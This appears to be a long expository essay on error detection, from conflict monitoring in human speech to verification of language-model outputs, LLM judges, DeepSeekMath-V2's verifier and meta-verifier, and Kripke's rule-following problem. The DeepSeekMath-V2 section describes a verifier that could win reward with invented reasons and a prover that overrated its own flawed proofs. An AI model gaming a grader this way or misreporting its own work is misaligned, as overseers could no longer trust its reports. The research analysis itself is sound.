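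Suppose a speaker sees a cat, and the word "cat" has an activation of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The conflict is the product of the two activations, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the activations are 0.5 and 0.45 instead, the conflict is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. An alarm set at 0.15 would let the word pass in the first case and stop it in the second. The calculation uses only the two activations, so it doesn't require knowing which word is right.

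A simulation by Yeung and colleagues offers an explanation of why conflict accompanies error. In the simulated task, people see three letters, such as HSH, and press one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. Random noise sometimes pushes the wrong response over the threshold before the model has finished processing the letters. As processing continues, the correct response becomes more active, and the two responses conflict because both are briefly active. After a correct response, further processing only strengthens the response already made. The difference in conflict between wrong and correct trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response.

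On this account the system does get the right answer, but too late. This answers the objection that a system with the right answer should have produced it in the first place. The monitor doesn't have to identify the late answer as the right one, because it only detects that two responses are active. An older result by Patrick Rabbitt fits this account. Young adults who had to signal their errors caught 79% of them and took about 700 milliseconds, but they took only about 250 milliseconds when they corrected an error by making the response they should have made. If people had to detect an error before looking for the right answer, correcting should take longer than signalling.

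In *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011) applied conflict monitoring to speech. In their model, as Roelofs describes it, a picture of a cat activates features such as "feline" and "meowing", which activate words, which activate sounds. After eight time steps, the model selects the most active word and measures the conflict among words. Eight steps later, it does the same for sounds. If either conflict exceeds a set level, the model rejects the response.

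Their measure is the difference between the two highest activations, and a small difference means high conflict. Nozari argues against using the product of the two activations because it can be the same for a tie and a clear winner. For example, two words at 0.3 each have a product of 0.09, and so do words at 0.9 and 0.1. The difference is 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

In simulations, conflict was typically much higher for errors than for correct words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker note that one setting of the alarm caught about half of the errors and stopped fewer than 1% of the correct words. They add that the model doesn't explain what happens after the alarm, including how the speaker finds the right word.

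### What the evidence supports

People with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, sometimes call a cat a dog and say "no", but can't produce the right word. Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz found in 2017 that these rejections without a correction were more common for errors of meaning (38%) than for errors of sound (8%), and came faster than attempts to correct the error. Nozari, who reports these results, also describes a man who said "igloo", the right word, after many attempts but kept trying, as if he had not recognised it.

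The rejections show that a speaker can detect a wrong word without being able to produce the right one. They are weaker evidence against Levelt, since a speaker who can't find the word "cat" may still have the concept and reject "dog" because its meaning doesn't fit. The man who passed over "igloo" is harder for Levelt to explain, because a comparison with a clear target should have made him stop.

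Nozari and colleagues ran a more specific test with 29 people with aphasia. They used each person's naming errors to estimate the damage to two sets of connections in the model, those from meanings to words and those from words to sounds. They counted an error as detected if the person rejected the word or tried to repair it. If people detect errors through conflict, damage should make conflict a less useful signal, because weak connections produce near-ties on correct trials too.

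The results matched this prediction for each type of error. People with stronger connections from meanings to words detected more of their errors of meaning, and people with stronger connections from words to sounds detected more of their errors of sound. Neither the strength of the other set of connections nor comprehension scores predicted detection of that type of error. Nozari's (2011) thesis, which has the same title as the paper, *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, calls the overall link between error detection and production skill strong. It also reports the same relationship for word errors in 62 children and in 20 English-Spanish bilinguals speaking their second language.

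Roelofs objects that the patients rejected their words after saying them, so they may have detected the errors by listening. Nozari answers that a listener hears only the finished word, and that listening wouldn't explain why each type of error follows damage to one part of the system. Her answer is persuasive, although a correlation can't rule out a third ability that varies with both.

It is less certain that self-monitoring is unrelated to comprehension. Roelofs cites a study by Dean and colleagues of 48 people with aphasia, in which the two were correlated. He also argues that brain damage can impair someone's understanding of other people's speech while sparing the inner loop. In one case, a woman who could barely identify sounds of any kind still corrected many of her own mispronunciations.

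#### The brain's response to errors

Electrodes on the scalp record a negative voltage around the time of a wrong response, usually peaking about 100 milliseconds later. This voltage, called the error-related negativity, probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes. Yeung and colleagues argue that it reflects conflict between responses. Their simulation reproduced a finding that had seemed to contradict this theory. After errors, the negativity was larger for uniform letters such as HHH than for mixed ones such as HSH, although mixed letters should create more conflict. All three letters in HHH support the correct response, so after an error that response quickly gains strength and competes strongly with the wrong one. The researchers hadn't adjusted the model to fit brain recordings, so the match supports their theory.

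Speech errors produce a similar negativity. Trewartha and Phillips (2013), in *Detecting self-produced speech errors before and after articulation*, found this when they showed 16 people words such as "ripped" and asked them to swap the p for a b and say "ribbed". Words that people went on to say wrong also produced a larger positive wave before they spoke, which may mean the brain had detected an error or the risk of one.

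Neither signal shows which mechanism detected the error. Roelofs points out that a monitor that compares words with intentions could find the error and send a signal to the same region of the brain. He also cites experiments in which conditions with more conflict produced a smaller negativity. Nozari replies that what matters is how well conflict separates right from wrong, not the absolute amount of it. If a task also creates high conflict on correct trials, the separation is worse and the response to errors may be weaker. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers state in advance how much conflict they expect on both kinds of trial.

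Brain imaging has given less support to conflict monitoring. Runnqvist, Chanoine and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebellar and Cortical Correlates of Internal and External Speech Error Monitoring*, scanned 24 French speakers with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The speakers read word pairs that made them more likely to swap the first sounds of a later pair. In an English equivalent, a swap in "mole sail" gives the real words "sole mail", while a swap in "mole fence" gives the nonsense "fole mence". Speakers made these errors on 3.9% of trials when the swap gave real words and 1.5% when it gave nonsense. The researchers therefore assumed that more inner monitoring takes place when a swap would give real words, even if the speaker gets the words right.

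The study examined three sets of brain regions, one for each account of how speakers monitor their speech. Comprehension-based monitoring should involve the temporal lobe, conflict monitoring should involve the medial frontal cortex, and forward modelling, in which the brain predicts the results of its own commands, should involve the cerebellum. All three sets of regions responded more to spoken errors than to correct speech. But on correct trials, only one of the selected regions, in the right cerebellum, responded more when an error was likely. This is evidence against both Levelt's inner loop and conflict monitoring as explanations of how people prevent errors before they speak.

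It isn't strong evidence, because the difference in conflict between the two kinds of correct trial may have been too small for a study of this size to detect. Also, in Nozari's account, the medial frontal cortex receives signals that more control is needed, so the conflict itself could arise in the areas that choose words.

### Confident errors and harmless ties

The conflict formula gives the same value if the right word and the wrong word trade places. The table gives both measures for a speaker who sees a cat and says whichever word is more active.

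| Activation of "cat" | Activation of "dog" | Word spoken | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | "cat" (right) | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | "dog" (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | "cat" (right) | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | "dog" (wrong) | 0.225 | 0.05 |

An alarm with a threshold of 0.15 on the product stops both close calls, although one was right, and lets through both clear winners, including the one that was wrong. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because each right answer in the table has the same score as a wrong one. Changing the formula doesn't help either if it still uses only the two activations and ignores which word each belongs to. Conflict is useful only if errors are usually close calls, which depends on the speaker and can't be learned from the formula.

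Late information can make some confident errors detectable. If "dog" is more active at first but "cat" catches up, conflict rises. Nozari describes a related monitor that compares activations at two moments, using the earlier state as a provisional target for the later one, and signals an error if the most active word has changed. But if the speaker has mistaken a fox for a dog, "dog" may be the most active word throughout, and neither monitor will detect the error. Levelt's loop won't either, because the word fits what the speaker meant to say. A language model that learned a wrong name for the winner of the Rosenblatt Award could likewise fail to detect its error, which matters when developers use a model's own confidence as a reward.

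The opposite mistake occurs when several words would fit. Nozari mentions that the idea of not giving in to pressure can bring to mind both "resistance" and "resilience". If the two are nearly tied, conflict is high even though either word may be acceptable.

### Who sets the alarm?

Someone or something has to set a threshold for how much conflict is too much, because a conflict of 0.225 is not a probability of error. In a simulation, the researchers can set it because they know which picture the model was supposed to name and can count errors caught and correct words stopped. For real speakers, Nozari leaves the decision to a separate process that weighs missed errors against correct words stopped. She assumes speakers usually want to avoid stopping at correct words, but they can shift the threshold, and they repair more of their errors when an experimenter stresses accuracy.

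The best setting for an error alarm depends on how often the speaker is wrong. Suppose an alarm catches half of all errors and also stops 1% of correct words. If a person with aphasia makes 100 errors in 1,000 words, it stops 50 errors and 9 correct words, so about 85% of the stops are justified. If a fluent speaker makes one error in 1,000 words and its rates stay the same, about 95% of the stops are false alarms.

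It also depends on what the mistakes cost. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing an error and $C_f$ the cost of stopping at a correct word. Stopping is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{conflict}) > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless stop, the speaker should stop whenever the probability of error is above 0.2. The speaker may know how bad each outcome is, but converting a conflict of 0.225 into a probability requires knowing how often words with about that much conflict turned out to be wrong. That requires some cases in which the errors were found by means other than conflict.

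One can set the alarm without any such cases by stopping at the 5% of words with the most conflict. This fixes how often the speaker stops, but doesn't determine how many of those stops are justified.

Speakers can also get feedback from listeners, who may look puzzled, ask "which dog?" or bring the wrong object. Speakers hear themselves too, so the comprehension system could help set the alarm's threshold, even though the alarm works without it. Both kinds of feedback would show which words had failed, and the alarm could use that information without receiving the right words. But someone who mistakes a fox for a dog will hear nothing wrong with "dog", and will learn of the mistake only from a listener who has seen the animal properly.

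## Tasks where checking is easier than producing

A conflict monitor misses confident errors because it examines only the system that made them. For some tasks, a checker can instead test the answer against the question. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to reach 83, the first that divides 8051 exactly. A cleverer solver might notice that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

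One multiplication also exposes a wrong answer. Since 81 × 99 is 8019, a checker can reject 81 × 99 as the factorization of any other number without knowing the right factors. Factoring is therefore a counterexample to the assumption, in the checker's dilemma, that a monitor without the right answer can't tell a wrong output from a right one. The checker isn't superfluous either, since it has the right answer only after somebody else has found it.

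The standard in such cases is the task's own definition, which we can write as a relation $R$ between a question $x$ and an answer $y$:

$$y \text{ is correct for } x \iff R(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is 8051, $y$ is a pair of whole numbers, and $R$ requires both to be greater than 1 and their product to be $x$. The solver has to search for a pair that satisfies $R$, while the checker only has to test a given pair. Nobody needs an answer key, because $R$ defines what counts as correct and the number to compare the product with, 8051, is given in the question. No part of the checker has to be a judge itself, because multiplication breaks down into simple operations on digits.

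The definition of a correct answer has to be complete. If it leaves out "greater than 1", the answer 1 × 8051 passes because the multiplication is correct. Many tasks also have no relation between question and answer that is easy to test. Adding up the distances on a proposed shortest route through fifty towns gives its length but doesn't show that no other route is shorter. And if the question is who received the Rosenblatt Award, a checker can't test the answer "Michio Sugeno" by calculation.

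### What proof checkers and tests settle

Mathematicians can check proofs mechanically with a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean. They write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. Finding a proof may take a person years, but checking it usually takes a computer seconds or minutes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof as guaranteed to be correct once such a program has accepted it.

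The guarantee covers the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original claim into that statement. For example, the claim that subtracting 5 from a whole number never gives a negative result is false, since 3 − 5 is −2. But if someone enters it in Lean as a claim about natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a proof of it, because its subtraction for natural numbers returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The proof is valid, but it proves a different claim. A translator can also write down assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the resulting theorem can be proved whether or not the original claim is true.

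Lean can't compare the formal statement with what its author meant, so a person or a learned judge has to do it. That is usually far less work than checking the proof, since a statement of a few lines can have a proof many thousands of lines long.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, but others don't, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result is formalised, Lean checks the steps and a mathematician can concentrate on the statement. The other proofs are also correct only if every step follows, but Lean can't check ordinary prose, so somebody has to follow the argument.

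A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Passing tests show less than a Lean proof because they cover only the chosen inputs. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests expect 5 for (2, 5) and 3 for (1, 3). A function that always returns the second number passes both tests, though it is wrong whenever the first number is larger.

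Tests can reject correct programs too, for example by requiring an error message that the task description never mentioned. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that uses tests to grade solutions. The auditors examined 138 problems that models had often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower in the rest of the set, because problems that models often fail are the most likely to have faulty tests, but those 82 alone are about 16% of the whole set. The expected result in a test is a kind of reference answer, and its reliability, like that of the SimpleQA references, depends on how well people wrote it.

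Developers still seem to prefer mechanical checks where they can get them. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) classified 50 published routines that let AI systems write and revise software without step-by-step instructions. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check such as a program's exit code, another fifth on a fixed rule, and 22% on a language model's judgment. All 50 came from one public catalogue, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

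### How much better do language models check?

A task can have an easy check that a given language model is unable to carry out. To measure how much a model's checking adds, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap. A model $f$ answers each question many times, a model $g$ scores the answers, and a filter drops those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy after filtering minus the accuracy before:

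$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

$J$ is the average accuracy, $\hat{u}_g$ is the score from $g$, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Suppose 40 of 100 answers to a question are right, and the filter keeps 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the filter kept 50 at random, accuracy would stay near 40% and the gap would be about zero. The comparison is always among answers to the same question, so recognising which questions are easy doesn't increase the gap.

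A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however well it checks. Song and colleagues therefore also compute a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. In the example, the gain is 20 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is one third.

In most of the experiments, a model checked its own answers. Models of many sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families gave 128 answers to each question and scored each answer once. On school mathematics and harder competition problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all methods of checking, although they got some answers right. Medium and large models gained if they wrote out their reasoning before scoring. The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model.

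The gains were often small. In one comparison, the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) improved by 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three checking methods, and by 3.65 points when the filter kept only answers that passed all three.

Song and colleagues also chose two tasks at opposite extremes. Trivia questions should have almost no gap, because a model that never learned a fact can neither produce it nor recognise it. Sudoku should have a large gap, because all known methods for solving it take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while checking a completed grid only requires confirming that no row, column or block repeats a number. The researchers used small four-by-four puzzles. The table gives their results for Qwen-2 models, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

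| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Best trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

On trivia, having a candidate answer to recognise added less than one point, as predicted. On sudoku, the largest model roughly tripled its accuracy by filtering its own answers, while the smaller ones gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of checking mathematics but not of checking sudoku. So even when a task is mathematically easier to check than to do, checking may be no easier for a particular model.

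When one model answered and another checked, the gap was larger with a stronger verifier and smaller with a stronger generator, apparently because a stronger generator's errors are harder to detect. This is a problem for using a weaker model to check a more powerful one. The gap also shrank almost to zero after a model trained on its own filtered answers for two or three rounds.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the sudoku result may no longer hold for small models, since later training could easily include such puzzles. The trivia result should last longer, because a bigger model has the same difficulty with any fact it never learned. A search engine could change that by letting a model look for a page that confirms "Michio Sugeno", which may be easier than finding the name without a candidate.

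### Self-correction

Self-correction takes more than filtering answers, because the model has to detect an error and replace it with something better without spoiling answers that were already right. Several early papers reported that language models were bad at this, including Huang et al. (2023), Stechly et al. (2024) and Kamoi et al. (2024). Afoud and Wu cite the 2023 paper as evidence that accuracy falls when a model checks itself without outside feedback.

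A model can lower its accuracy by checking its own answers. Suppose it gets 180 of 200 answers right. On review, it objects to 10 of the 20 wrong answers and corrects 5 of them. It also objects to 18 of the right answers, only a tenth of them, and makes 9 of those wrong. It now has 176 right answers, so its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%. The more accurate the model is at the start, the fewer false objections it can make before review lowers its accuracy.

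More recent experiments found similar results when the checker lacked information it needed. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a system revise its answers using reports from a language-model judge. One test used instructions with constraints that a program can check. The system's original answers met 84% of the constraints. After revision based on reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the answers met only 70%, and each further round made them worse. The answers met 87% when the system was told to revise but given no report, and 90% when it was given a correct list of the failed constraints.

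Hiding the whole task from the judge is extreme, but showing it the user's request without the constraints harmed the system almost as much. This omission happens in practice if the constraints are in separate instructions that the judge doesn't receive. On question answering, where the judge saw the question but not the source material, the system also ended below its starting point. On arithmetic, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

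An example from the same research shows what such a judge misses. Someone asked the average cost of building a second storey onto a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to give a figure. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, since the reply sounded careful and didn't guess. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

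More expensive judges did little better without the sources. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on another set of claims. This is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of up to 17 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The researchers had made predictions in advance from a theory of control systems, and fewer than half met the standard they had set, which counts against the theory more than against the measurements.

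In these cases, anyone with the right document could easily check the output. Whether the judge's prompt included that document mattered more than how capable the judge was.

### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Many questions have a single right answer but no check that is easier than working the answer out. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, and the question is how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. She has paid only $3,000 by the end of the year, so she must record another $4,875 as owed. A checker has to do roughly the same accounting to see what is wrong with an answer of $1,125.

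Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Six language models then answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 responses received three human annotations of whether it was correct, and the researchers dropped the 14% without clear agreement.

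Five of the six models also served as judges. They judged with a human reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or without a reference. The researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly, so they could compare its judging on those questions with its judging on the rest. They measured agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

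Without a correct reference, judges agreed well with people only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o picked the better of two responses using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with people (kappa) fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on those it could not. Providing a human reference largely fixed this and improved every judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, could judge better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

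A reference helps mostly because it is correct, and less because a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answer and 0.69 with a human one. With a deliberately wrong reference, it fell to 0.21. So a wrong reference can be worse than none, and the people who wrote and verified the references supplied knowledge that the judges lacked.

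These results fit the checker's dilemma better than factoring does. On questions like Abigail's, a judge without the right answer had very little to help it tell wrong responses from right ones. The dilemma's premise about missing answers therefore holds for only some tasks, and a judge's good record on questions it can answer is weak evidence that its verdicts on harder ones are correct.

Even a correct reference is useful only if the judge follows it. Lee and colleagues changed the reference answers and found that judges often didn't grade by the new ones when they conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict requires overriding their own belief. Such training would also make judges more likely to follow a wrong reference.

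Newer models also depend on references. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares 14 models built for quick verdicts with larger models that reason at length. With a reference answer, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on a test of correctness, and their scores did not differ statistically significantly from those of Anthropic's Opus or GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But a reference helps only where there is a single right answer. On a test of following precise instructions, which many responses can satisfy, one small model scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist of requirements. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that showing a judge of news summaries a correct summary next to the original article removed 82% of the precision it had gained from the article, perhaps because a good summary can differ from the reference without being wrong.

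### A proof verifier and its checker

Proofs in ordinary language fall between factoring and Abigail's lease. A reader can find a flaw in a proof without having a correct one, but has to understand the argument. DeepSeekMath-V2, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, relies on a learned judge to check such proofs. Earlier systems had learned mathematics from rewards for correct final answers, but those rewards are useless for tasks that ask for a proof instead of a final number.

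Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a language model write solutions. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof, listing any problems, and to give it a score. Its reward was

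$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's. The verifier never received a model solution. The experts' scores were its training signal, and at the moment of judging it had only the problem, the proof and a marking guide.

The verifier can earn this reward without finding the real mistake. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because step 4 divides by zero. If the verifier also gives 0, but because of an imaginary mistake in step 9, it still gets the full reward. Over time it could learn to recognise bad proofs by their general style and invent the reasons.

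To close the loophole, experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and rates whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

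The format term is 1 if the analysis has the required layout. A verifier that gives the right score for a made-up reason now gets no reward, because $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0. With this reward, the average quality of analyses of unseen proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, so part of it may come from analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being more truthful.

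The researchers then used the verifier to reward a model that writes proofs. At first, when this model had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made accurate self-assessment worth about a quarter of the reward. A response with a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and analyzes it accurately, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

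#### Where people come in

Experts scored the first proofs and the first analyses, so both verifiers learned what counts as an error from people. As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the researchers gradually automated the labelling. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier wrote several analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier assessed each analysis that reported a problem several times. An analysis was accepted if most of those assessments confirmed it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were accepted, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, it received a 1. Shao and colleagues report that, when checked, these labels agreed well with expert judgments.

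Human experts also graded the final results. They found that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Their marks are better evidence than the verifier's scores because the system had no part in producing them.

Shao and colleagues give no explicit argument for stopping at two verifiers, but their finding that checking a report of a flaw is easier than finding the flaw, and that models learn it from less data, helps to explain the choice. A reader has to examine every step of a long proof to find a flaw, but can check a report that step 4 divides by zero by going straight to step 4. A third verifier would have to check the meta-verifier's assessment of the report, which is nearly the same job as checking the report, so the task would hardly get any easier. It would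 also need its own standard, whereas the experts had already provided one for the meta-verifier.

The meta-verifier protects the labels against invented flaws much better than against missed ones, because in the automatic labelling it assesses only analyses that report a problem. To guard against missed flaws, the system tests each proof repeatedly, up to 64 times in its most thorough mode. If each analysis has a one-in-five chance of catching a certain flaw, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. But all 64 analyses come from the same model, so if it cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, every attempt will miss it. The meta-verifier will then have no report to check, and the proof will pass unless an expert reads it.

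## What makes a judge's verdict right or wrong

Suppose a proof contains a false step and DeepSeek's verifier misses it in all 64 of its analyses. The verifier has made a mistake even though its verdicts all agree, so something other than those verdicts must make the proof wrong. We can't find out what that is by examining the verifier's internal workings, just as we can't learn that "recieved" is a misspelling by examining a spelling checker's circuits.

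Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives an example of judgment without an independent standard. In section 258, a man keeps a diary of a certain sensation and writes "S" on every day he has it. He can't define S for anyone, so he has only his impression that today's sensation is the same as the earlier ones. If that impression is mistaken, nothing distinguishes the mistake from a correct entry. Wittgenstein says one would like to conclude that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". He adds that this only means we can't talk about "right" here.

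In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, someone tries to check his memory of a train's departure time by remembering how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein says this is a check only if the remembered page can itself be tested. Otherwise, relying on it is like buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that what the first one said was true.

The two examples have different faults. The newspaper's report is true or false regardless of what is in the other copies, but the reader has no evidence of which it is. In the diarist's case, there is no fact for the entries to get wrong. A language model that grades its own answer about the Rosenblatt Award is in the newspaper reader's position, because somebody did receive the award in 2010. A model that scores essays for "quality" is closer to the diarist's position if nobody has defined quality and the scores serve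 as the definition. It could then give the same essay 4 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday without either score being a mistake.

### Kripke on what dispositions leave open

The philosopher Saul Kripke developed these remarks into a general argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and somebody now asks her for 68 plus 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

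$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done fits both addition and quus, and if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, ask the same question about language models, with the training data in place of her past sums.

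Kripke gives three objections to the reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, but they still have a sum. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she will answer 115, and if her dispositions determined what she meant, 115 would be the right answer to the question as she understood it. She could then never make a systematic mistake. Third, her dispositions are facts about what she will say, which don't answer the sceptic's question about what she should say.

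A machine's physical behaviour can't determine whether the machine has gone wrong, even though that behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's memory or attention. Kripke points out that an actual adding machine also has room for only finitely many numbers, and that its wires can melt and its gears can slip. We call a slipped gear a malfunction because the machine has departed from what its designer intended. Another designer might have wanted gears that slip at exactly that point, and for her the same machine, behaving in the same way, would be working perfectly. The written program doesn't settle the question either, because the sceptic can give its symbols a quus-like reading too.

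*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a trained network that sorts cats from dogs and whose successes fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Suppose that all the cats in its training pictures had pointed ears and slit pupils, and all the dogs had floppy ears and round pupils. Both rules would give the same answer for every training picture, but different answers for some animals outside the training set.

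| Animal | Ears | Pupils | Ear rule | Pupil rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in training | pointed | slit | "cat" | "cat" |
| Dog in training | floppy | round | "dog" | "dog" |
| Husky | pointed | round | "cat" | "dog" |
| Scottish Fold cat | folded | slit | "dog" | "cat" |

If the network calls a husky a cat, we can find out why, for example by changing only the ears in the picture and seeing whether the answer changes. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* argues that because one network can fit several rules, we have reason to look beyond its behaviour at the mechanism that produces it. But even if we learn that the network uses ears, "cat" is still the wrong answer, because huskies are dogs and the network's builders wanted it to recognise dogs.

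#### Replies from simplicity and bias

Kripke argued that we can't answer the sceptic by saying that addition is simpler than quus. Simplicity helps us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is such a fact. The corresponding proposal for networks is to build in an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some functions rather than others from the same data. A bias can explain why the network learned to use ears, but not why it should have used something else. To choose a bias toward addition because it is correct, someone must already have decided that addition is the correct function.

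Barman and colleagues also trained and tested models on addition. The models were nearly always right on numbers no longer than those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six published methods for improving this often helped, but none eliminated the collapse. The researchers say the plus/quus problem predicts such failures. That seems too strong, since Kripke's argument has no implications for what any system will do. Even a model that correctly added numbers of every length we tried would fit infinitely many functions other than addition. The experiment is good evidence about what the models learned, but their answers on longer numbers count as wrong only because the experimenters chose addition as the target.

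*Machines of Meaning* (2024) offers a different kind of reply, in which norms come from meaning and don't have to produce it. If the woman means addition, it follows that she should say 125, and we don't need an extra fact with an obligation built into it. This may answer Kripke's complaint that we can't derive what someone should say from their dispositions, but it doesn't explain what makes it true that she means addition.

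### Functions that come from a history

The philosophers of mind Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked for that fact in the past. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is how hearts helped earlier animals survive. We can therefore call the stopped heart defective without asking what anybody intended. Theories that explain mental content this way are called teleosemantic, from the Greek word for purpose.

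The standard example, as told in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026), is a frog that snaps at flies. When a fly crosses the frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue strikes. Frogs whose cells tracked flies survived and had offspring, while those whose cells fired at shadows went hungry, so the firing now has the function of indicating prey. If an experimenter rolls a metal pellet past the frog and it snaps, the firing has failed to do what it was selected for, and so it misrepresents the pellet as prey. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age just as reliably, but they don't have the function of indicating it, because no tree survived because its rings showed its age.

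Dretske put more weight on learning within a single life. In one of his examples, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, gets sick, and then avoids similar-looking butterflies. An inner state that responds to the markings now controls the bird's behaviour because of what it indicated. Training a network is more like this than like evolution, since it changes a single system without needing a new generation.

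Millikan answered Kripke in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. His ancestors encountered females from only finitely many directions, so their flights also fit a "quoverfly" rule that makes an exception for some direction they never encountered. But they caught females because their turns matched the geometry of interception, and the exception played no part. The same geometry applies to the direction they never encountered. So the rule the male should follow is the one that explains why his ancestors succeeded, even if he is too tired to follow it.

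#### Several functions for one frog

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the history doesn't determine a single function. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, so snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things worked equally well. If the function is to indicate flies, the frog is wrong about the pellet, but if it is to indicate small, dark, moving things, the frog is right. This is the same problem as with the ears and the pupils, with natural selection in place of the labels.

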